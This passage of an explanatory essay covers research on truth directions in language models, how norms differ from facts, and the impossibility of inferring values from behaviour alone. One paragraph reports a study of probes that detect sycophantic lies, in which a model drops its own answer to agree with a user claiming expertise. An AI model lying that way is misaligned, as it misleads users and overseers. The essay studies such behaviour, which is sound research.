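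The 2024 results are evidence that learning to predict text gives a model some information about entailment, but they are also evidence against the 2022 explanation of where that information comes from. A sentence and what it entails usually share a topic and many words, which could make the entailed sentence more likely even for a model with little grasp of entailment. The researchers' test did better than sentence length, but that comparison does not rule out an effect of shared words.

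### Why keeping track of truth lowers the loss

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers a different explanation of how truth could help a system that only predicts text. It proposes that true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to say the Earth is flat. A model that registers the first claim as false can give the second a higher probability.

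To study this, they designed a world of very short texts. Each text has two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "the capital of France", "Paris", "Churchill's nationality", "British". A hidden bit, T, determines whether the whole text is true. With probability ρ it is true, and both attributes are correct. Otherwise both are chosen at random from a list of A attributes. True and false texts do not differ in style.

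Two models that have both memorised the facts can differ in how well they predict the second attribute. A model that ignores T always gives the correct attribute a probability of ρ + (1 − ρ)/A. A model that infers T from the first attribute has no loss on true texts and a loss of log₂ A on false ones, where nobody could do better than guess. As A grows, the advantage of the second model approaches the binary entropy of ρ:

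H(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

Suppose that 80 per cent of texts are true. The model that ignores T gives the correct attribute a probability of about 0.8, which adds log₂(1/0.8), or 0.32 bits, to its loss on each true text. On a false text it has only 0.2 to spread over the wrong attributes, which adds log₂(1/0.2), or 2.32 bits. Tracking T would therefore reduce the average loss by 0.8 × 0.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 0.72 bits. The reduction is a full bit if half the texts are true but only 0.08 bits if 99 per cent are, so a model gains least from tracking truth in the most reliable collections of text.

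The same reasoning could apply to a writer's nationality, mood or moral outlook:

1. Something that the text never states influences several parts of it.
2. The earlier parts give evidence of what it is.
3. A model that infers it can therefore predict the later parts better.
4. Training favours whatever lowers the loss, so it tends to produce models that represent this hidden variable.

The last step is the least certain, because the saving may be too small to matter, or the network may find a shortcut that saves nearly as much. In real text, an encyclopaedic style is a good sign of accuracy, so a model could track style instead of truth. The artificial world excludes this shortcut by design, so it shows that a network can learn to track truth without it, but not whether a large model relies on truth or style.

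Ravfogel and colleagues looked for clustering of falsehoods in 2,913 news articles in which annotators had labelled how certain each event was. Of the mentions labelled as certain, 2.09 per cent were "certain-false". Two mentions from the same article were both certain-false with a probability of 0.0009, about twice the 0.00044 expected by chance. So if one mention is certain-false, the probability that another in the same article is too rises from 2.1 to about 4.3 per cent. This link is much weaker than in the artificial world, where one attribute determines the status of the other. On these figures, knowing the status of one mention reduces the uncertainty about another by only about 0.0003 bits on average. The labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a strike did not take place would count as certain-false. The figures are therefore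 only indirect evidence that falsehoods cluster.

### How a small network learns to tell true from false

To test whether the saving is enough to change a network, Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers (the type of network behind most language models) on the artificial texts. With 512 subjects, 512 attributes and 99 per cent true texts, learning went through two phases. Within about 1,000 batches of examples, the network had memorised the facts and predicted the correct attribute even in false texts. For thousands more batches, a probe could not tell true texts from false. At around 7,500 batches, the two separated abruptly along a direction in the hidden states. At about the same time, the network became less confident of the correct attribute in false texts, as it should.

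A simplified one-layer version shows how this can work. When the network reads a subject and an attribute, it adds a vector for the attribute it has memorised and subtracts one for the attribute it reads. These largely cancel if the attributes match, so a true statement leaves a shorter vector than a false one. The network then rescales every vector to the same length. This enlarges whatever else a short vector contains, including the signal for the second attribute, so the network's next prediction is more confident after a true statement. Without the rescaling, no straight line separates true statements from false ones.

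Ravfogel and colleagues saw the same two phases in small networks trained on pairs of English sentences that were both true or both false. They do not claim that large models use this exact mechanism, but they tested two of its consequences on Llama 3 8B. Putting two false sentences rather than two true ones before a factual statement made the correct final word about 4.5 times less likely. Steering the hidden states from the average for false statements towards the average for true ones tended to make the correct word more likely again. These results support the claim that a large model adjusts its predictions to the reliability of what it has just read, and they are better evidence for it than the news figures.

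### Negation and new domains

The small network checks whether a subject and an attribute belong together. In sentences without the word "not", this is the same as checking truth. But "Vienna is not in Austria" is false even though it pairs the city with the right country.

In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) examined how negation affects truth probes across the layers of four post-trained models. They trained the probes on plain statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and tested them on negated ones. In layers 4 to 10 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probes scored nearly all true negated statements as false and nearly all false ones as true. From the middle layers on, the same kind of probe classified negated statements well.

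A model of hidden states from Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler helps to explain the reversal. It treats the hidden state for a statement as

h = μ + τg + τpq

where μ is an average, τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for plain statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction g marks truth in general, while q marks something that reverses when "not" is added. A probe that has seen only plain statements learns roughly g + q. Among negated statements, truth lies along g − q. The probe's response is then (g + q) · (g − q) = |g|² − |q|², which is negative whenever q is the larger of the two. Poulis and colleagues found that q accounted for nearly four times as much of the truth-related variation as g at layer 7, about as much at layer 12, and less in the later layers.

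All four of those models had been post-trained, so Laubrock's six base models are a better test of prediction alone. In two of the six, a probe trained on plain statements got negated ones backwards even deep in the network, and supervised fine-tuning corrected the reversal. Yet the hidden states of all six contained the truth of negated statements, and two of them also answered questions about such statements perfectly. Prediction alone can therefore teach a model to combine a fact with "not", but it does not reliably produce one truth direction for both plain and negated statements.

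Including negated statements in a probe's training data helps a great deal. *Social Priors* (2026) uses one 32-billion-parameter model to fit a general direction on statements about cities, Spanish–English translations and the negations of both. It tests the direction unchanged in 15 models on 200 new statements. The chance that a random true statement scored higher than a random false one was between 0.94 and 1.00. But when the threshold let through only 1 per cent of false statements, the probe identified just half of the true ones in the typical model.

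Probes can also fail on statements that contain no negation. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares the truth probes that Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark published in 2023 with classifiers that use only the wording. Probes trained on comparisons of numbers classified 97 per cent of statements about translations correctly, compared with 49 per cent for the wording-only classifiers, so the probes had learned something more general than word patterns. But in the smaller of two models, a probe trained only on "larger than" statements classified just 7 per cent of "smaller than" statements correctly. This is far below chance, which suggests that the probe had learned something like whether the bigger number comes first.

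Multi-step problems are harder still. When Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements about how many of two cities are in a country, it scored 0.57 on lists of five cities, where 0.5 is chance. A probe trained directly on the longer lists reached 0.82, so the information was present but lay in a different direction.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest that models have many truth directions, some general and some specific to one domain. In a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, probes transferred well between definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and everyday ethics, but scored only about 0.55 at detecting sycophantic lies, in which the model abandons its own answer to agree with a user who claims expertise. A probe trained on all the domains together detected these lies too. Post-training seems partly responsible for the gap,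 since a probe trained on the other domains except ethics scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base model and 0.62 in the assistant.

In a smaller Llama model, steering along most of the domain-specific directions slightly strengthened the model's preference for correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly weakened it. Ying and colleagues think the general direction may be a blend of the specific ones, useful for detecting falsehood but not used by the model. If so, it would not count as a representation of truth by Millière and Buckner's standard, which requires that the system use the information.

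### Truth or agreement with the majority?

Ravfogel and colleagues define the "true" attribute as the one that appears most often with a subject in the training data. One objection is that this defines popularity rather than truth. If most documents named Sydney as the capital of Australia, a network that learned this way would treat "Sydney" as true and "Canberra" as false.

*Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (Krestnikov, 2026) tested whether models favour the truth even when correct solutions are not in the majority. Krestnikov trained models from scratch on mathematical problems that each appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. Each model's score was the probability it gave the correct solution, as a share of the total it gave that solution and every error that could have been generated. A model that simply reproduced the frequencies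 in its training data would score 50 per cent. When the errors were random, the largest model in the main experiment, with 86 million parameters, scored 59 per cent. When the errors came from one consistent false rule for each type of problem, models of all sizes scored between 43 and 49 per cent, slightly below 50 because the wrong solutions were shorter.

Training in these experiments therefore favoured truth over scattered mistakes, but not over a coherent alternative. The exception was one consistent rule that spoiled only the first multiplication in a calculation, over which training slightly favoured truth. The success of truth probes on fiction is consistent with this. "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor" is true according to a book but false as a report of real events, so a direction that marks it as true is tracking what an accepted body of text says. People also call the sentence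 true, but they can usually explain the difference between truth in a story and truth about the world.

The best reply is that real falsehoods are rarely as self-contained as Krestnikov's rules. The claim that Sydney is Australia's capital conflicts with all the documents that place the parliament, the High Court and the embassies in Canberra. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial world lacks such logical connections between facts. Ordinary text comes from both careful and careless writers, and keeping track of what the careful ones would say should help a model predict it, even when they are outnumbered. Agreement among sources would then be the model's evidence for truth, as it is for a person who has never been to Australia.

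This reply does not cover an error that is as widespread and coherent as the truth. A person with only the same documents could not detect such an error either, so the fault is in the data. Readings from measuring instruments could supply the missing evidence. It is harder to say what instrument could decide between two equally coherent moral codes.

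## What sets norms apart from facts about what people approve

No instrument measures wrongness directly, so a learning system has to learn about it from what people write, and people write about conduct in several ways. In an office with an honesty box beside the coffee machine, "Hardly anyone here pays" describes how people behave. "Everyone here thinks you should pay" reports a norm, and someone who believes the coffee ought to be free could say it truthfully. "You should pay" normally expresses an endorsed norm, one that the speaker accepts as binding.

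The wording of a sentence doesn't always show whether the speaker is stating a norm or describing people. When a child has just hit someone and a parent says "We don't hit people", the sentence is false as a description of the family, but the parent is using it to lay down a norm.

### Behaviour, reported norms and endorsed norms

Even perfectly regular behaviour may involve no norm. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) repeats the example of animals in a dry landscape that all drink at the same water source. Drinking there is not a norm, because the landscape alone explains it. A norm also needs members of the group to maintain the pattern, for instance by pressuring those who depart from it. *Technohybridism* (2026) summarises the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's definition, which says that a social norm exists when people prefer to follow a rule provided that they expect others to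 follow it, and believe that others expect the same of them and may punish them if they don't.

On this definition, whether the office has a norm about coffee is a question of fact, which a visitor could settle by finding out what people there expect of one another. Endorsing the norm is different, because someone who sincerely says "You should pay" doesn't have to take it back after learning that nobody else in the office agrees.

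To predict text well, a model must to some extent distinguish reporting a norm from accepting it, since a columnist who reports the norm against tax evasion in order to mock it will continue differently from one who endorses it. But a writer's acceptance of a norm is another fact about the writer, and a model could represent that fact without endorsing anything.

In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination*, Bhargava, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026) tested whether models distinguish what is likely to happen from what should happen. They used 697 scenarios in which two people with identical qualifications compete for a job, apply for housing or face some other decision, but differ in characteristics such as race, gender or class. They asked six models who was likely to do better and, separately, who should. They took equal treatment as the standard for "should", whereas a good prediction may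 have to reflect discrimination. They scored each model by how often it treated the two people equally on "should" minus how often it did so on "likely".

Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.55 and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.52. GPT-5.5 scored −0.14 because it gave equal verdicts slightly more often when predicting than when deciding. Some scenarios included an instruction to select one candidate, and without that instruction GPT-5.5 scored 0.02. Removing single words from a simplified version of the prompts shifted a model's average by up to 0.46, so the exact scores mean little, though the differences between models are large. All six models had been post-trained.

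*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their post-trained versions at predicting about 10,000 decisions people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. The base model did better in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. But the post-trained model won more often on one-off games (by about four to one) and on choices between lotteries (about two to one). Shapira and colleagues infer that post-training shifts predictions towards conduct that people endorse and away from the bluffing and retaliation they actually engage in.

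However, their term "normative" covers standards that can conflict. For one-off games, they compare the models' predictions with the game-theoretic solution. In a prisoner's dilemma, that solution is to betray one's partner, which human raters are unlikely to reward in a chatbot. A safer conclusion is that predictive training gives a model a good picture of how people treat each other over time, and that post-training distorts that picture.

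### Moral and conventional norms

Norms also differ in how far they depend on a group's approval. In studies that began in the 1970s, the psychologist Elliot Turiel and colleagues asked children about breaking various rules. Even young children tended to say that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting a classmate would still be wrong. Turiel called the first kind of norm conventional and the second moral. Children generally treated moral norms as more serious, applied them to other places too, and justified them by pointing to harm or unfairness.

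For a conventional norm, facts about the group largely determine what one ought to do. Drivers in Sweden ought to have kept left until 3 September 1967, when the country switched to driving on the right. But most people would deny that a country could make torture right by approving of it. How strongly people condemn something is a poor guide to whether the norm against it is conventional, since they condemn driving on the wrong side of the road more strongly than they condemn small lies. To capture this distinction, a model has to learn what people would say if the rule or the authority changed.

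The division was less clear in later research. Jonathan Haidt and colleagues found that many participants in Brazil and the United States said offensive but harmless acts, such as a family eating its pet dog after a car had killed it, were wrong everywhere. Judgments about harm can also depend on authority. Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that people were more willing to accept a ship's officer whipping a sailor three centuries ago, when the rules allowed it, than today.

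### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume complained in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that writers on morals slide from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* gives the principle that philosophers now call Hume's law: no valid argument leads from purely non-evaluative premises to an evaluative conclusion, except in trivial ways. It seems to yield a quick argument against learning norms from text:

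1. Text gives a learner only facts about what people wrote.
2. No set of purely non-evaluative facts entails that anyone ought to do anything.
3. So nothing that a learner gets from text entails that anyone ought to do anything.

The exception for trivial cases answers a puzzle from the logician Arthur Prior. "Vienna is in Austria" entails "Vienna is in Austria or stealing is wrong". If the longer sentence is evaluative, a fact has entailed an evaluation. If it is not, it and another non-evaluative premise, "Vienna is not in Austria", together entail "stealing is wrong". Neither argument gives anyone a reason not to steal, so most philosophers have qualified the law rather than given it up.

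The argument shows only that facts about what people approve of don't entail norms. "Many people wrote that Vienna is in Austria" doesn't entail that Vienna is in Austria either. Readers conclude that it is because they trust the writers, and someone who trusts writers about theft can likewise conclude that stealing is wrong. Children plainly take moral beliefs on trust, though philosophers disagree about how far anyone should.

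Some defenders of the is-ought gap hold that it blocks every kind of reasonable inference from facts to norms, not just entailment. On this stronger view, a learner needs an evaluative premise to start from, such as that people's moral judgments are generally sound. Children need one too, since what they observe is adults frowning, shouting and saying "wrong". Hume's law leaves open which concepts a learner can acquire. Training changes a network causally, and it could produce a system that distinguishes wrong acts from permitted ones, or even one that avoids wrong acts, without the system having deduced a norm from a fact.

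Nor does the law favour the added-ingredient view. That an act hurt somebody, that it was horrible to watch and that it cost the learner a reward are all facts, and none of them entails that the act was wrong. If Hume's law stopped a text-trained model from grasping norms, it would also stop a robot with cameras, feelings and a reward signal. (The gap has a formal counterpart in research on inferring goals from behaviour.)

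### What people call normal

People's everyday concepts do not always separate "is" from "ought" the way Hume's law does in arguments. Bear and Knobe, in *Normality* (2017), asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as how many hours of television a person watches in a day. About a third of the participants estimated the average, a third gave the ideal, and a third said what amount was normal. For television, the estimated average was four hours, but the amount people considered normal was around three.

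The amount people called normal lay between the average and the ideal for 70 per cent of the quantities, compared with a third expected by chance. Both the average and the ideal helped to predict that amount, and the average had about twice the weight (0.70 against 0.33 on a logarithmic scale). Bear and Knobe chose quantities for which they expected the average and the ideal to differ. Each participant answered only one kind of question, so this study shows a blend across the group rather than within any one person. In a further study, people who learned statistical and evaluative information about an unfamiliar category combined the two into a single notion of what was normal for it.

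Children similarly treat what is common as required. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* describes research in which children aged 4 to 13 heard that a group commonly listened to a certain kind of music. The children disapproved of a member who listened to something else, and gave reasons such as "that's not allowed".

In *A Theory of LLM Sampling*, Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2024) looked for the same blend in language models. They invented a hobby called "glubbing" and gave GPT-4 a hundred people's glubbing hours, each with a grade. The hours averaged about 45. They asked GPT-4 to pick a sample number of hours. Its picks averaged 46.7 when more hours earned better grades, 36.5 when fewer hours did, and 45 when the grades favoured the middle. In all three cases, GPT-4 gave the average almost exactly when asked for it, so it had not misread the numbers.

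They also asked the model about 500 real quantities, prompting it separately for the average, the ideal and a sample. In 304 of the 444 usable cases, or 68 per cent, the sample fell on the ideal side of the average. Base models also leaned towards the ideal, though less strongly than their post-trained versions. For Llama 3 70B, the figure was 73 per cent for the base version and 78 per cent for the post-trained one. For the 8-billion-parameter model, it was 61 per cent and 72 per cent respectively. Of the five base Llama models, only the smallest Llama 2 showed no statistically significant lean.

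Predictive training alone can therefore produce the blend, but that doesn't mean a base model values anything. Much writing about television or exercise is advice, and a system that reproduced it faithfully would lean towards the ideal because the text does. The resemblance to people is also limited. How far GPT-4 leaned towards the ideal for a given quantity was almost uncorrelated with how far people did (a correlation of −0.02).

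### Moral sentences in arguments

If moral sentences only vented feelings, one might expect moral writing to have no logic for a learner to pick up. According to expressivism, someone who calls an act wrong is expressing disapproval, or some similar attitude, rather than describing the act. In the 1960s Peter Geach drew on Gottlob Frege's logic to raise an objection, which philosophers now call the Frege–Geach problem. It concerns inferences such as this:

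1. Lying is wrong.
2. If lying is wrong, getting your little brother to lie is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to lie is wrong.

The inference is clearly valid. Asserting line 1 expresses disapproval of lying, but asserting line 2 does not, since someone who thinks lying is fine could also assert it. So if the meaning of "wrong" lies in the disapproval it expresses, "lying is wrong" means something different in each line. The inference would then be invalid, like reasoning that because banks lend money and the Danube has banks, the Danube's banks lend money.

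Simon Blackburn replied that line 2 expresses disapproval of condemning lying without also condemning getting one's brother to lie. A person who accepts the first two lines and rejects the third therefore has the combination of attitudes they disapprove of. Critics objected that this person only fails to live up to a standard, whereas someone who accepts the premises of a valid argument and denies its conclusion contradicts themselves.

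Allan Gibbard replies by extending the idea of possible worlds, so that the content of a sentence is a set of pairs (w, n), where w is a possible world and n is a complete system of norms. Line 1 leaves only systems that forbid lying. Line 2 excludes any system that forbids lying but permits getting your brother to lie. The remaining systems forbid both, so line 3 holds in all of them. Lines 1 and 2 therefore entail line 3 because one set is contained in another, just as "John has at least two cats" entails "John has a cat".

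Negation still causes difficulty for expressivists. Someone who has never thought about lying doesn't think it is wrong, but that is not the same as thinking it isn't wrong. Thinking it isn't wrong requires some further attitude, such as tolerance. Nicholas Unwin and Mark Schroeder have pressed expressivists to explain why tolerating an act is inconsistent with disapproving of it, and not just a different attitude.

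This dispute matters less than it might seem for a model that learns from text. People deny moral sentences, put them in conditionals and draw conclusions from them, just as they do with factual sentences, so a predictive model has the same kind of evidence about how both are used in arguments. Expressivism therefore gives no reason to expect the model to fail at moral inference. It does imply that a system which produces "lying is wrong" without disapproving of anything has not made a moral judgment, however well it reasons with the sentence.

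### Cruelty and the outsider

Philosophers call words such as "wrong" and "good" thin because they evaluate an act without describing it much, and call "cruel", "rude" and "generous" thick because they do both. Philippa Foot used "rude" in 1958 to attack Hume's law. She argued that anyone who accepts that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude, and yet calling it rude condemns it.

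R. M. Hare replied that the same reasoning would force people to accept values they reject. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adapts the reply to the word "lewd". By that reasoning, an overt sexual display must be lewd, and therefore bad in some way, but a person can agree that the display was overtly sexual and see nothing bad in it. This may show only that the person avoids the word. In Foot's comparison, a dried plum is still a prune even if somebody refuses to call it one.

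John McDowell's argument of 1981 asks whether the description in a thick word can be separated from the evaluation at all. Applied to "cruel", it runs roughly as follows:

1. If "cruel" combined a description that settles which acts are cruel with a separate negative attitude, someone could learn to pick out cruel acts from the description alone, without understanding what people have against cruelty.
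2. Nobody could pick out new cases correctly without understanding that.
3. So "cruel" does not divide in this way.

Premise 2 is usually supported by the claim that no descriptive pattern unites cruel acts. Taunting a prisoner, refusing to speak to a child for a week and pulling the wings off a fly have little in common as physical or even social events. They seem to belong together only to someone who sees what is bad about them. But a person can understand a point of view without accepting it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Concepts* cites Bernard Williams's view that anthropologists who want to predict how a community will use "chaste" must at least imaginatively grasp the word's point.

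Premise 1 is plausible only if the description alone determines which cases count. Stephan Burton proposed that "selfish" means roughly "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". The descriptive and evaluative parts are still distinct on this proposal, but the description alone doesn't pick out the selfish acts, so McDowell's argument doesn't apply to it. Kirchin (2017), in *Thick Evaluation*, rejects any such division and treats "cruel" as a purely evaluative concept that is more specific than "bad".

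Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have argued against the idea behind premise 2. People learn "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then agree about many new ones. This agreement would be a miracle, they say, if the examples had no pattern in common, so there must be one, even if nobody can state it. McDowell's defenders can answer that the pattern exists but is evaluative.

A text-trained model that applied "cruel" to new cases as well as competent speakers do would refute premise 2 only if it had no grasp of what is bad about cruelty. But text is full of information about that, since stories about cruel acts also describe the victims' pain and the narrators' disgust. Even GPT-3.5, which learned from text alone, produced ratings of how good or bad words seem that closely matched people's. The model's success could therefore mean that an outsider can master the word,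 or that predicting text turns an outsider into someone who understands the insiders' point of view. Both possibilities support the sufficiency view, at least for using the word and representing the distinction.

Researchers could separate these possibilities by training a model on text without evaluative language and then teaching it "cruel" from labelled examples. An experiment with simpler concepts is a step towards this. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, wrote short rules about clothing, school meals, pet dogs and online comments. They asked one group of people whether an item had features that a rule prohibited, such as a high sugar content in a meal, and asked another group whether the item broke the rule. An item broke a rule simply by having any prohibited feature, but the second group found fewer violations than the first group's answers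 implied. The average gap was under 8 percentage points for clothing and comments, and between 15 and 20 for meals and pets.

Balagopalan and colleagues then trained ordinary image and text classifiers on the two sets of answers. The classifiers trained on the factual answers found too many violations, while those trained on people's verdicts came closer to human judgment. McDowell would expect people's verdicts to differ from the result of applying a rule to the facts. It is harder to reconcile premise 2 with the finding that an image classifier could learn part of that difference from labels, since the classifier has no view of what school meals should be like. But outperforming another classifier falls far short of mastering a concept like cruelty, and unfamiliar cases would be a harder test.

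### Moral Twin Earth

Two people who apply a word consistently may still be talking about different things. Hilary Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet whose inhabitants use the word "water" for a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. If a visitor from Earth says "Water is H₂O" and a local replies "Water is not H₂O", both are right, because they are talking about different liquids. Richard Boyd and some other moral realists proposed that moral words refer in a similar way, to whatever properties regulate how people use them over time.

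Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons responded in the early 1990s by imagining Moral Twin Earth. People there also use "right" and "wrong" to judge conduct and decide what to do. Suppose that our use of "wrong" ultimately responds to how acts affect people's welfare, while theirs responds to whether acts violate certain duties. Someone from Earth says that a lie that would save five lives is not wrong, and someone from Moral Twin Earth says that it is. Horgan and Timmons argue:

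1. If moral words refer to whatever regulates their use, the two speakers refer to different properties by "wrong".
2. In that case they do not really disagree, any more than the two speakers do about water.
3. But they do disagree.
4. So moral words do not refer to whatever regulates their use.

Premise 3 rests on intuition, and David Plunkett and Tim Sundell have questioned what it shows. People can argue about whether a racehorse is an athlete while agreeing on every fact about the horse, because they disagree about how to use the word. The two speakers might likewise be disagreeing about what "wrong" should mean. Expressivists accept premise 3 and explain it by the speakers' attitudes, since one is for telling the lie and the other is against it. Other philosophers, including Ralph Wedgwood, think moral words do refer, but that their role in deciding what to do helps determine what they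 refer to.

The argument also creates a problem for extending Coelho Mollo and Millière's account of referential grounding to morals. Imagine one model that learns from the books of Earth and another that learns from those of Moral Twin Earth. If what an internal state refers to depends on what training selected it to track, the state behind "wrong" would be about welfare in one model and about duty in the other. Their answers about the lie would then be compatible, although anyone who asked both models for advice would think that they disagreed. (Real training text mixes writers of both kinds, which makes it harder still to say which property a single model's state would be about.)

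If Wedgwood is right, a model that only predicts what writers would say does not use "wrong" in deciding what to do, because it makes no decisions of its own that its judgments could guide. The word, as the model uses it, could still get its reference from the people whose books the model learned from.

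## Whether norms can be inferred from what people do and say

A model that learns from books, whether on Earth or Moral Twin Earth, learns from what people call right and wrong. A learner that only watches people has less evidence, because it must infer what they value from what they do.

Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning try to build programs that infer norms from behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which scores actions, and looks for behaviour that earns a high score. Inverse reinforcement learning works out the reward function from the behaviour. A program that only copied a driver would also copy the driver's mistakes, but one that inferred the driver's goals might drive better or cope with an unfamiliar city. Most methods assume that people choose what best serves their goals, apart from random mistakes. But people's mistakes are often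 systematic, as when they repeatedly underestimate how long a job will take.

### Three explanations of the same behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a program could infer without assuming that people choose well. They describe a person using two unknowns. The reward function R gives every action in every situation a number between −1 and 1. The planner p is whatever turns those rewards into conduct, including biases, habits and forgetfulness. Together they produce the policy π, which specifies what the person does in each situation:

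p(R) = π

The observer knows π completely and has to find p and R. Suppose that someone eats cake every day. At least three explanations fit:

| What the person wants | Reward for eating | Reward for refusing | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cake | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
| To avoid cake | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Nothing either way | 0 | 0 | Eats from habit, whatever the rewards |

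All three explanations predict cake tomorrow and every day after that, so watching the person for longer cannot show which one is correct. Following the person to a bakery or on holiday would not help either, because the same three kinds of explanation can be constructed for any policy, however complicated.

The general theorem is that for every policy and every reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof is simply to choose a planner that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. The cake-eater's behaviour is therefore consistent with caring only about world peace and pursuing it very badly.

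Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities. Doubling every reward changes neither the person's choices nor their ranking of the options, so that ambiguity is harmless. Other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch a perfectly rational person in enough different environments. The ambiguity between wants and mistakes remains even then, because the observer does not know that the person is rational.

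The ambiguity matters to anyone who wants to help. Suppose a helper must decide whether to buy cake, and the right decision is worth 1 point to the person and the wrong one −1. If the person wants to avoid cake, a helper who always buys it falls 2 points short of the best result. A helper who tosses a coin falls 1 point short on average, whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that a helper with no information about the rewards cannot guarantee a shortfall smaller than half the largest possible one.

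### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might expect this preference to rule out the explanation that a person wants to avoid cake but always chooses the worse option, because it seems needlessly odd.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity, K. Take any pair (p, R) that fits the behaviour. A short instruction applies p to R and produces π. Another short instruction turns π into the habit explanation: ignore the rewards and do π. So for some small constant c,

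K(habit explanation) ≤ K(p, R) + c

This holds for every pair that fits, including the simplest one, so the habit explanation is never much more complex than the simplest. The same reasoning covers the other two rows of the table. (The constant depends on the programming language, and someone could contrive a language in which the true explanation is a single symbol. The proof assumes a language in which basic steps like these are short.)

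A second result is that behaviour stays the same if every reward changes sign and the planner treats each reward as its opposite. Describing this reversal takes very little code, so even if the correct account of what somebody wants were the simplest, the opposite account would be almost as simple.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a realistic account would be more complex than the three in the table. It would have to include, for example, how much irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay, and why this effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to specify which choices count as mistakes, and people and cultures disagree about that. Even if the conjecture is false, choosing the simplest account would still not show whether someone wants cake or wants to avoid it.

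Changing the measure of simplicity does not help much. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not rule out the habit explanation, because acting from habit takes no longer than the behaviour itself. Limiting only the complexity of the rewards also favours the habit explanation, which needs no rewards. Limiting only the complexity of the planner favours the explanation that the person always takes the highest reward.

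Many philosophers think that wanting something partly consists in being disposed to get it. If they are right, the second row of the table does not describe a possible person, because a wish that sends someone to the cake shop every day is not a wish to avoid cake. This view excludes people who always act against what they want, but it allows for the ordinary case of a dieter who wants to avoid cake and gives in every evening. To distinguish the dieter from someone who simply likes cake, an observer needs some idea of how people typically fail to do what they want, and the theorem shows that the observer cannot infer this from their behaviour alone.

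### The assumptions an observer needs

Armstrong and Mindermann call what is missing "normative assumptions". These are beliefs about which rewards people are likely to have, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that an observer cannot deduce from observation. The probability formula shows where they enter:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p), with the sum running over all planners p

To calculate how likely the behaviour is given a set of wants, the observer must already have P(p), the probability of each way of turning wants into action.

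Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, give some examples of assumptions. One is that people who are red in the face and shouting insults are probably angry, and that this is not good. Another is that moral values matter more than tastes. The first is so obvious that a programmer might build it in without noticing, perhaps while correcting "obvious errors" in the data.

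Armstrong and Mindermann describe their theorem as an instance of Hume's gap between "is" and "ought", with behaviour as the "is" and the reward function as the "ought". The comparison is loose, because what a person wants is also a fact about that person. One can know that a thief wants a bicycle without thinking that the thief ought to have it. Even if we could infer what people value from what they do, which is the step the theorem addresses, we would still face Hume's gap between what they value and what anyone ought to do.

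The theorem also shows a difference between learning wants and learning truth through prediction. In the artificial world where a hidden bit made whole texts true or false, a network that inferred the bit predicted better, but the three explanations of the cake-eater predict equally well and so have the same loss. Because a network has limited data in practice, representing goals could help it predict what the person will do in an unfamiliar bakery. But the reversed explanation makes the same prediction there. Training on behaviour could therefore produce an internal state that works like a goal without determining whether it stands for something the person wants or wants to avoid.

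Examining the person's thought processes might settle more. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only four tens could beat. One explanation is that she wants the money and has worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Another is that she wants to flatter Bob by losing, and takes his confidence as a sign of a very strong hand. Telling these explanations apart raises the symbol grounding problem again, because an observer has to know which states in Alice's brain are about the cards and which are about Bob.

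### Whether speech supplies the missing assumptions

People also talk about what they do. The cake-eater may say "I really must stop", praise a friend for refusing dessert, and explain that Tuesday's slice was only to please the host. Such remarks indicate which actions reflect the person's values, which are lapses and which are mere politeness. The normative assumptions were supposed to make these distinctions. A model that learns from text is trained on vast numbers of such remarks.

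However, the theorem also applies to speech, because speaking is something people do. A full policy includes every sentence the person would say in every situation, and for any rewards, some planner would produce those sentences. The person who says "I really must stop" may love cake, have no intention of stopping and want to seem disciplined. To treat the remark as evidence of a wish to stop, a learner has to assume that people are usually sincere and know their own minds. Further remarks cannot establish this, because interpreting them requires the same assumption.

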